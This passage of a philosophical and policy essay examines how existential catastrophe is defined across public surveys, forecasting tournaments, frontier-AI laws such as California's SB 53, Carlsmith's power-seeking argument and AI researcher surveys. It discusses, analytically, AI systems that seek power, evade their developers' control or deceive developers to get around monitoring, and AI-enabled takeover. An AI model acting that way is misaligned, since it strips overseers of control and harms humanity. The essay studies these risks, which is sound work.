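A later set of surveys included China. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked whether extinction within the next hundred years would be good, bad or neither. In two American samples, 69 percent of 185 people and 66 percent of 251 said it would be bad, as did 70 percent of 143 people in China. Between 7 and 9 percent in each sample said it would be good, and the rest said neither.

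About two thirds of people in both countries think that extinction would be bad. The samples came from online survey panels, and the Chinese one was small, so they may not represent either country well. Coleman and colleagues also did not compare extinction with a catastrophe that humanity survives, so the evidence on whether people find it *uniquely* bad still comes from Britain and the United States. Their second American survey defined extinction as an outcome in which "no human being will ever live anymore", without mentioning successors, so it is unclear whether participants who called it bad would have felt the same about being replaced by *Gedanken experimentus*.

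When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans why extinction would be bad, the reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure of our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. On average, participants considered extinction bad even if it involved no suffering. This is some evidence that ordinary people care about more than the deaths, even if not enough to pass the test with the 80 percent catastrophe.

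People's answers about priorities depended heavily on how the researchers asked. In the first American survey, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But when participants in the second survey ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes. In another experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues first asked half of them about a risk to a city of a million people. This lowered the median chance of extinction that people said would justify making it the top priority from 20 percent to 9.5 percent, but had no detectable effect on how they ranked extinction against other issues. Wide agreement with a sentence about extinction, like the one from the Center for AI Safety, therefore may not show what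 people would give up to prevent it.

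## Thresholds of deaths and damage in forecasting and law

Forecasters and lawmakers have to define their terms more precisely than the Center for AI Safety's statement did, since hundreds of people could sign it without agreeing on exactly what counts as extinction. Two forecasters who disagree about the chance of a catastrophe need to know that they are answering the same question, and a state that fines companies for hiding a catastrophic risk has to specify what counts as one. How much of humanity's potential an event would destroy is not a practical test for either purpose, so forecasters and lawmakers use numbers of deaths, dollars and years instead.

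### A tenth of humanity

ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that global catastrophic risks "lack a single crisp definition". One precise definition requires a disaster to kill a certain share of the world's population, such as 10 percent. With eight billion people alive, that is 800 million deaths, or 32 times the death toll Ord gives for Covid. The Second World War killed about 3 percent of the people then alive, well below this threshold.

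Setting the threshold as a share of the population rather than a fixed number of deaths reflects a view about what matters. A disaster that killed 100 million people would have qualified in 1800, when about a billion were alive, but one that killed 700 million today would not. That is strange if every death matters equally, but it makes more sense if the aim is to identify disasters that might cause civilization to collapse, because a society's chance of recovering depends partly on how many people are left.

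A threshold stated as a share of the population also needs a time limit. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. A plague that killed 11 percent in a single year would qualify, but a famine that killed 1 percent every year for thirty years would not, because it would never kill more than 5 percent within five years. If births kept the world's population at eight billion, the famine would kill about 2.4 billion people.

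### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the tournament as bringing together experts on the various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The organizers treated humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. This threshold is convenient, but it doesn't mark a known biological limit. Torres cites estimates that a population might need anywhere from 150 to 40,000 people to persist, so 4,000 survivors could conceivably recover and 10,000 could be too few.

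The median expert estimated a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a 6 percent chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster estimated 9 percent and 1 percent.

Despite the tournament's name, neither question was about existential catastrophe in Bostrom's or Ord's sense. The experts' figure for that should be at least 6 percent, because extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, but it could be above 20 percent, because other kinds, such as a permanent dictatorship, need not kill a tenth of humanity. Ord's estimate of one in six falls between the experts' two figures, but this is not evidence that they agree with him.

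Forecasters who correctly predict extinction would not be alive to collect a prize, so on such questions the organizers rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would forecast. The exact criteria were therefore useful mainly for ensuring that everyone was forecasting the same thing, and much less for checking the answer.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 shorter-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters, 169 people in all, were about equally accurate, so their record so far gives no reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk. Accuracy over three years also doesn't rule out large errors in forecasts about the next eighty.

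The Forecasting Research Institute still uses the 10 percent figure in a newer panel. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a round of questions in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the chance of a disaster from any source that kills more than a tenth of humanity, and the chance of such a disaster directly caused by AI. In a separate question, they estimated how likely the ten largest economies are to slide into authoritarianism. It makes sense to ask about this separately because a count of deaths would miss it, but one large country losing its democracy is still far from a permanent world dictatorship.

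### A million years of collapse

In the spring of 2023 the institute tried to find out why people disagree so much about the danger from AI. This time the organizers did ask about existential catastrophe, so they had to define it. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, included human extinction and also "unrecoverable collapse", which could take either of two forms:

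- World output stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years without a break, starting before 2100.
- The human population stays below one million for at least a million years without a break, starting before 2100.

These criteria set numerical thresholds for two of Ord's three forms of existential catastrophe, extinction and unrecovered collapse, but leave out permanent dystopia. They also address Torres's objection that Bostrom's word "permanent" excludes a civilization crippled for a billion years, since a million years is enough to meet them. In practice, though, a million years, about three times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed, is no easier to verify than permanence.

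The output criterion involves a judgment about which kinds of life amount to collapse. Suppose a war leaves only 50 million people, and after some hard decades their descendants settle into comfortable lives on $15,000 a year each, a little more than the world average in 2022. Their total output is $750 billion, which counts as an unrecoverable collapse if it lasts for a million years. If 100 million people lived the same way, output would be $1.5 trillion and would not count as a collapse. A totalist might welcome a criterion that depends on the number of people, but someone who cares about how well people live, and not how many there are, would find it hard to defend.

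The table applies the criteria to this case and to three from earlier sections. The last column leaves out the separate criterion of extinction.

| Event | More than 10% of people die within five years | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | Unrecoverable collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plague kills 60% of people, and humanity fully recovers | Yes | No | No |
| A permanent world dictatorship takes over with few deaths and keeps a large economy | No | No | No |
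| Everyone becomes infertile, painlessly, in 2027 | No | No | Only if output falls below $1 trillion before 2100 |
| A war leaves 50 million people, whose descendants live on $15,000 a year | Yes | No | Yes |

The sterilization, the most surprising case, makes extinction certain, but in 2100 the youngest people would be in their seventies, and hundreds of millions of them would probably still be alive. A forecasting question needs a date, so it can fail to count a catastrophe that is inevitable by then but has not yet happened. Greaves's formula would count the sterilization as a catastrophe in 2027, at least for anyone who gives the unborn some weight.

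Still, shared criteria made the disagreement much easier to interpret. The study had eleven participants who were concerned about AI and eleven skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks of reading and argument, the concerned group's median estimate that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the skeptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Both groups were estimating the chance of the same events, so they must disagree about what is likely to happen. If the question had been about humanity's potential, some of this gap might have come from different ideas of a good future.

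The two groups' forecasts were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years. The concerned group's median probability was 40 percent and the skeptics' was 30 percent. Besides extinction, the outcomes included a 50 percent fall in the human population because of misaligned AI (AI that doesn't share human aims) and a fall in human well-being to below 4 out of 10 because of AI. These totals don't show how much of the convergence came from the longer period and how much from the added outcomes. The longer period probably explains much of it, because the concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the skeptics spread it more evenly over the millennium.

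One skeptic wrote that governments should respond to a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying just as they would to a 25 percent chance. If humanity recovered, a disaster on that scale would not be an existential catastrophe under the study's main definition, so the skeptics' figure of 0.12 percent does not include it.

The well-being score is the only one of the study's criteria that a rich and orderly dictatorship could easily meet. Surveyors can apply it without making any philosophical judgment. But it relies on people's own reports, so it could miss one of Ord's desired dystopias, such as a world permanently under one religion, where people might report a score of 9.

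### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The US Congress gave "existential risk" its narrowest meaning in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of the U.S. Code, which defines the term as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Here "potential" refers to the possibility of a disaster, not to what humanity could achieve.

The Act defines global catastrophic risk without figures, referring to events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization" on a global scale. An official who applies the definition has to decide what counts as harming a civilization or setting it back. A permanent dictatorship could well qualify, while a pleasant technological plateau presumably would not, because staying at the same level is not a setback.

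A third definition in the Act combines the two terms and is looser than either. "Global catastrophic and existential threats" include any threat that may cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure", and the failure need not be worldwide. Read literally, the definition could cover a threat to a single country's power grid.

This vagueness probably does little harm, because officials use these definitions to write an assessment, and nobody is fined for misjudging whether an event would set civilization back. The Secretary of Homeland Security helps coordinate the assessment and has to report to Congress every ten years.

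States that want to regulate companies need something firmer. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers of "frontier models", AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computer operations. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's work on such a model, or its use, will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. More than $1 billion in damage to property, or loss of it, also qualifies. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

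- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as rewritten by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same figures and nearly the same words. The governor has signed the final version, which takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). An Illinois law that takes effect on the same day has a definition that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls virtually identical.

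"Catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt in these laws, and more than 800 million killed in the institute's forecasting questions. The second figure is sixteen million times the first. A company that reports a 1 percent catastrophic risk under SB 53 and a forecaster who gives a 1 percent chance of catastrophe are making very different predictions.

Lawmakers arrived at the threshold of 50 people by revising earlier drafts, not by studying catastrophes. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft puts the threshold at more than 100 people, while the Assembly's *SB 53*, an analysis of a later version, puts it at more than 50. New York's bill also started at 100, as TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reported before the amendment. The threshold for property damage stayed at $1 billion.

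Those two figures imply a rough exchange rate between people and property. With a threshold of 100 people, $1 billion comes to $10 million per person, which MacAskill says is about what the US government is prepared to spend to save one American life. With a threshold of 50, it comes to $20 million. The legislators may never have thought of it this way, and putting two harms in the same class doesn't make them equally bad. But they had to make a value judgment about how much property damage would get a company the same legal treatment as 51 deaths.

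Deciding which harms to count involves a larger judgment. SB 53 covers intangible property, so if an unsupervised AI agent stole $1.1 billion in cryptocurrency without physically hurting anyone, the theft would exceed the threshold. An agent that destroyed public trust in an election would not exceed it unless it also caused injuries or property losses. Someone who values self-government more than cryptocurrency might reasonably want the law to count the harm to the election and not the theft.

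The requirement of a single incident works like the tournament's five-year limit. A hundred separate attacks that each killed 40 people would cause 4,000 deaths, but none would reach the threshold. The list of behaviors excludes other harms. If a model gave hospitals bad advice about doses and 60 patients died, the accident would probably not count as a catastrophic risk in the legal sense, because the model did not help with a weapon, commit anything like a crime, or escape anyone's control.

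The wording also still requires someone to judge which injuries are "serious", which oversight is "meaningful" and which risks are "material". These judgments are much more modest than those required by Bostrom's or Ord's definitions. A judge can decide whether losing a hand is a serious injury without any view of what humanity should do with the next billion years, and people who disagree completely about space settlement will usually give the same answer.

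"Material" is the hardest of these words to interpret, because the law specifies how large the harm must be but gives no figure for its probability. Suppose a model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a nerve gas attack that kills 60 people, and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a pandemic that kills all eight billion. The expected number of deaths is 0.06 from the gas and 8,000 from the pandemic. A company that reads "material" as "reasonably likely" might assess the attack and disregard the pandemic. The definition also allows the better reading, on which a risk can be material because the harm would be so large. The law lets companies set several tiers of thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which could reflect the difference between 60 deaths and eight billion, but it doesn't require them to.

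### What a legal trigger can leave out

Numerical thresholds avoid much of what Cremer and Kemp object to in the standard definitions. Counting deaths doesn't require a view of utopia, so people with very different ideals would get the same total. The main drawback is that a threshold can miss the cases that led Bostrom, Ord and Greaves to want a concept wider than extinction.

SB 53 would probably cover a violent world takeover that relied on AI, since it would almost certainly injure more than 50 people, but it might not cover a quiet one. For example, an elected government could use AI to monitor its opponents, stay within the law at every step, and gradually make itself impossible to remove, while few people died and the model did what its users told it to do. If this were the US government, the law would explicitly exclude the case, because its definition of catastrophic risk leaves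 out risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". California presumably added this exclusion because states have little power over federal agencies, not because its legislators thought such a government would be harmless.

A defender can reply that a legal trigger does not have to capture everything that matters. Most countries limit how much alcohol a driver may have in their blood. Police can measure alcohol at the roadside, but the limit was never meant to define dangerous driving, and an exhausted driver who has drunk nothing may be more dangerous than one just over it. Similarly, SB 53 uses the figure of 50 people to decide which risks companies must assess and disclose. This does not imply that 49 deaths are acceptable or that 51 are as bad as extinction.

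The reply is stronger because the law requires reports before a catastrophe happens. Developers also have to report "critical safety incidents", which include a loss of control that injures even one person. Even if nobody is hurt, they have to report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, provided that it does so outside a test designed to bring this out and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. California allows 15 days for a report and New York allows 72 hours, and both require a warning within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

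Reports of smaller incidents can also show lawmakers where a threshold is wrong. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, when acting too early could entrench bad rules and waiting could leave people exposed. On this account, the law should not be treated as the final law on advanced AI. California's legislators similarly write in the bill that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and that further legislation may then be needed.

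But companies that report on the harms the law requires them to look for, such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, will produce little evidence about whether their models could help make a government permanent. The drunk-driving limit works well partly because other laws cover reckless driving by sober people. SB 53 has no companion provision for a bloodless takeover, and New York and Illinois have the same gap because they adopted nearly the same definition.

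The reply also applies only to law. A company's statement that its model poses no catastrophic risk under SB 53 may be accurate, but it would be a mistake to treat it as an answer to whether AI could lead to a permanent dictatorship. Researchers who borrow the threshold because it is convenient would make the same mistake. They do not have to justify fines, so they can choose criteria that fit their question.

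Lawmakers could narrow the gap without adopting a theory of the best future. The rule about deceptive models requires a report when a model behaves in a certain way, regardless of how many people die. A similar rule could require developers to report any attempt to use a model to cancel elections or to give one person sole command of a country's armed forces. People could agree on whether someone had tried to cancel an election even while disagreeing about how bad a permanent dictatorship would be.

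## Describing the event and judging its value separately

Researchers can also define existential catastrophe in descriptive terms, or they can estimate the chance of a plainly described event and judge its value in a separate step.

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord suggested to Greaves, in correspondence, that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages. Scientists in some settings discourage explicit talk of good and bad, so they might discuss existential risk more readily if its definition avoided those terms. But Greaves thinks scientists can use an evaluative concept to decide which possible events deserve study, then study those events in neutral terms. For example, people fund cancer research because cancer is bad, but researchers can measure how fast a tumor grows without mentioning that it is bad.

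The other possible advantage is that people with different values could agree on which events qualify. Greaves doubts that this would clearly improve the discussion. Under Bostrom's criterion for permanent stagnation, someone who would welcome a permanent technological plateau has to say that this existential catastrophe would be a good thing. Under an evaluative definition, she can say that it isn't a catastrophe and her opponent will say that it is, but their disagreement is much the same.

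### What the word "permanent" leaves out

Rewriting an evaluative definition in descriptive terms brings in the author's own beliefs. It also often narrows the definition, because the author includes only the kinds of loss that seem most important in practice.

To show what the word "permanent" excludes, for example, Greaves returns to the case she calls Short-lived astronomical suffering, in which a sadist creates and tortures an astronomical number of people this century. Suppose that humanity's future is worth 100, of which 90 will come after 2200, and that the torture is worth −95. If extinction is worth 0, the sadist destroys 95 percent of the value at stake, which exceeds even the 90 percent cut-off. But people in 2200 can expect the remaining 90 with or without the sadist, so there is no loss from then on.

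The word excludes the sadist only if we measure, at each date, the value of the future from that date on. Greaves points out another reading, in which we keep counting value from the 2020s onward and the loss lasts forever because nobody can undo the torture.

On the reading Greaves needs, the definition leaves out an event nearly as bad as extinction. She accepts this because she considers the case unrealistic, a factual belief that could turn out to be wrong. If somebody found a way to create victims in such numbers, people who wanted to prevent it would have to drop the word or find another term. She mentions that a definition could also require the catastrophe to come from badly managed new technology, which would exclude asteroids and supervolcanoes. Each added condition makes the term more informative but narrows the range of cases it covers.

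### A separate premise about value

Researchers can separate the event from the judgment of its value, as Carlsmith (2021) does in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* by giving each its own premise. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that plan using a realistic picture of the world. Since power is useful for almost any goal, such systems might try to gain it in ways their builders did not intend. His argument has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it.

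| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an acceptable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
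| They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith offered his probabilities in April 2021 as unstable guesses, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent without giving new figures for the six premises. The restatement in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) still has separate premises for disempowerment and catastrophe, although they are no longer conditional on the premises before them.

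Only the last premise of Carlsmith's argument requires a definition of existential catastrophe. Carlsmith loosely follows Ord's definition but invites readers to substitute their own. A reader who gives this premise a probability of 50 percent gets 2.7 percent for the whole argument, without having to reconsider the 5.4 percent chance of disempowerment. Ord counted any loss of human control as existential risk in his one-in-ten estimate for AI, so a reader who would welcome some of those outcomes has no separate figure to change.

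Some people might give the last premise a lower probability because they expect all sufficiently intelligent beings to end up wanting what is right. Carlsmith doubts this. He argues that if we program a machine to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will not lead it to see that it ought to win. Others might lower the probability because they expect the machines to be conscious and happy, or to partly share human aims.

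These are largely beliefs about facts, so the last premise is not a pure judgment of value. Suppose two people both think there is a 40 percent chance that machines in control of the world would be conscious and live wonderful lives. A totalist who counts only the other 60 percent of cases as catastrophes gets 3.2 percent for the whole argument. Someone who thinks nothing could make up for the loss of human self-government gets 5.4 percent. Splitting the premise in two, with one part about what the machines would do and another about how good that would be, would show where they disagree.

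Anyone who changes the last premise also has to remember that it assumes the other five. It applies only after machines have done more than a trillion dollars of damage and taken power from almost everyone. A person who expects AI systems to be kind should probably lower the probabilities of the earlier premises first, because kind machines are less likely to cause such damage or take power.

Carlsmith limits the argument to disempowerment that people did not intend. He thinks sharing power with AI systems may turn out to be right, especially if they are conscious and cooperative, but he wants humanity to choose that path knowingly. The limit has a moral purpose, though he makes it part of the description of the event. It could also be hard to apply. If most people voted to hand over power and the rest objected, it would be unclear whether humanity had chosen to do so.

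### Surveys that combine extinction and disempowerment

The best-known survey question on the subject combines two events and part of the value judgment. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Each person received one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In a separate question, participants imagined machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100 percent among five possible long-run effects, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The table includes averages from a 2024 preprint with the same title.

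| What the question was about | Answers | Median | Average | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

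The words "similarly" and "severe" require respondents to judge which kinds of disempowerment are about as bad as extinction. Suppose someone sees a 2 percent chance that AI kills everyone and a 4 percent chance that it takes permanent control but lets people live in comfort. She should answer 6 percent if she considers comfortable powerlessness severe enough, and 2 percent if she doesn't. Readers can't tell from her answer alone which judgment she made.

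People who report the results often leave out disempowerment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that estimates of "doom" may refer to existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment, yet it reports the survey's average of 14.4 percent as an "extinction risk". Grace and colleagues themselves present the three questions under the heading "How Likely Is AI to Cause Human Extinction?"

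All three questions use the word "disempowerment", so the survey cannot show how much that word changed the answers. It does show that other changes in wording matter. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet people asked about loss of control gave higher probabilities on average, perhaps because a specific danger is easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, and the difference between the averages is larger than chance would easily explain.

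The preprint describes a more extreme case, in which Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways and got answers nearly a million times apart. Graduates who first saw the odds of some unlikely events gave much lower estimates.

The closest comparison for extinction alone is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Grace and colleagues report that the tournament's AI experts gave a median 3 percent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. This is lower than 5 percent, as we would expect if some of the 5 percent were for disempowerment. But the confidence interval for the experts' median is about 0.5 to 10 percent, and the participants, deadline and procedure were all different.

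Newer results do not isolate the effect of the phrase either. The October 2025 *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the group that ran the survey, describes the results of a 2024 round as "coming soon". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers an audience at Harvard that gave an average of 50.5 percent before the event. It adapted the 2023 question by adding the word "unimpeded" and offering ranges instead of a free choice of number, and people who attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most researchers. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, but people can favor that without thinking either extinction or disempowerment likely.

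In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the original question, word for word, to 241 language models. The median answer was 10 percent, and nine tenths of the models gave answers between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating their training data, which may include the published surveys. But a researcher could easily and cheaply ask them about extinction and disempowerment separately to see how much of the 10 percent each outcome accounts for.

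### Three endpoints

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate the outcomes that the surveys combine, and add a third:

- *Human extinction* means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- *Irreversible civilizational collapse* means that humanity permanently loses the capacity for a "viable human civilizational future", although people may survive.
- *Permanent human disempowerment* means that humanity permanently loses "meaningful influence over civilization's long-term trajectory" and any realistic way to regain it.

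They don't estimate how likely these endpoints are. If other researchers did, readers could decide for themselves which endpoints to count. But readers couldn't simply add the three probabilities, because the endpoints can overlap. For example, a civilization might collapse for good and its survivors later die out.

Extinction is the most factual of the three, but the word "viable" still requires a value judgment. Sienicki and Sienicki set no numerical threshold for collapse, so an assessor must decide which functions of civilization matter and how much recovery is enough. The recovery need not recreate today's institutions or technology. Ord's permanent foragers might survive for hundreds of thousands of years, so their way of life could be biologically viable. An assessor who says they still lack a viable civilizational future has to decide what a civilization must include. The definition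 also requires the loss to destroy or drastically curtail humanity's long-term potential, which raises the same questions as Bostrom's wording.

Sienicki and Sienicki explain "meaningful" more fully, saying that people have meaningful agency if they can use suitable institutions to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI. An observer could check much of this, for example whether court rulings still change what AI systems do. But the explanation doesn't specify how influence should be divided among people. If a human dictator controls every AI system, one person has enormous influence over the future and billions have none. Whether humanity has lost its influence then depends on whose influence matters. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that such questions require normative judgments.

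Sienicki and Sienicki separate the event of extinction from its value. They define the event as the disappearance of *Homo sapiens*, whatever comes afterwards. They classify it as existential on the stated assumption that it would also end humanity's prospects, and say that anyone who thinks successors could preserve those prospects would need to revise the classification. Such a reader can still use their analysis of how extinction might happen.

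### Choosing which events to list

One could object that value judgments still enter earlier, when researchers choose which events to describe. Nobody estimates the chance that people will permanently stop writing sonnets, because hardly anyone would consider it a catastrophe. A transhumanist might include a permanent ban on settling space, and someone concerned about animals might include a permanent expansion of factory farming. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* cites critics who think a preoccupation with speculative dangers distracts people from the discrimination and the harm to privacy and labor rights that AI already causes.

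The objection is correct, and it fits what Greaves says about how authors choose their descriptions. But a defender can still prefer to separate the event from its value, because readers can dispute a judgment they can see. Carlsmith admits that he hasn't thought very much about his 95 percent, but anyone who disagrees with it can replace it and redo the multiplication. Each respondent to the survey question gives only a single percentage, so readers can't see what that person considers "severe".

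This defense works less well for events that are missing from the list, because a reader can set the probability of the last premise to zero but can't adjust an estimate that nobody has made. In the 2023 survey, 73 percent of those asked said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues asked about concern over the next thirty years, not about the chance that such rule becomes permanent. It is also unclear whether their respondents would count such rule as disempowerment "of the human species", since the rulers would be human.

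Carlsmith acknowledges in a note that his estimate leaves out scenarios in which AI gives power to the wrong people. A reader mainly worried about a permanent human dictatorship therefore knows that his 5 percent does not cover it and that she needs a separate estimate.
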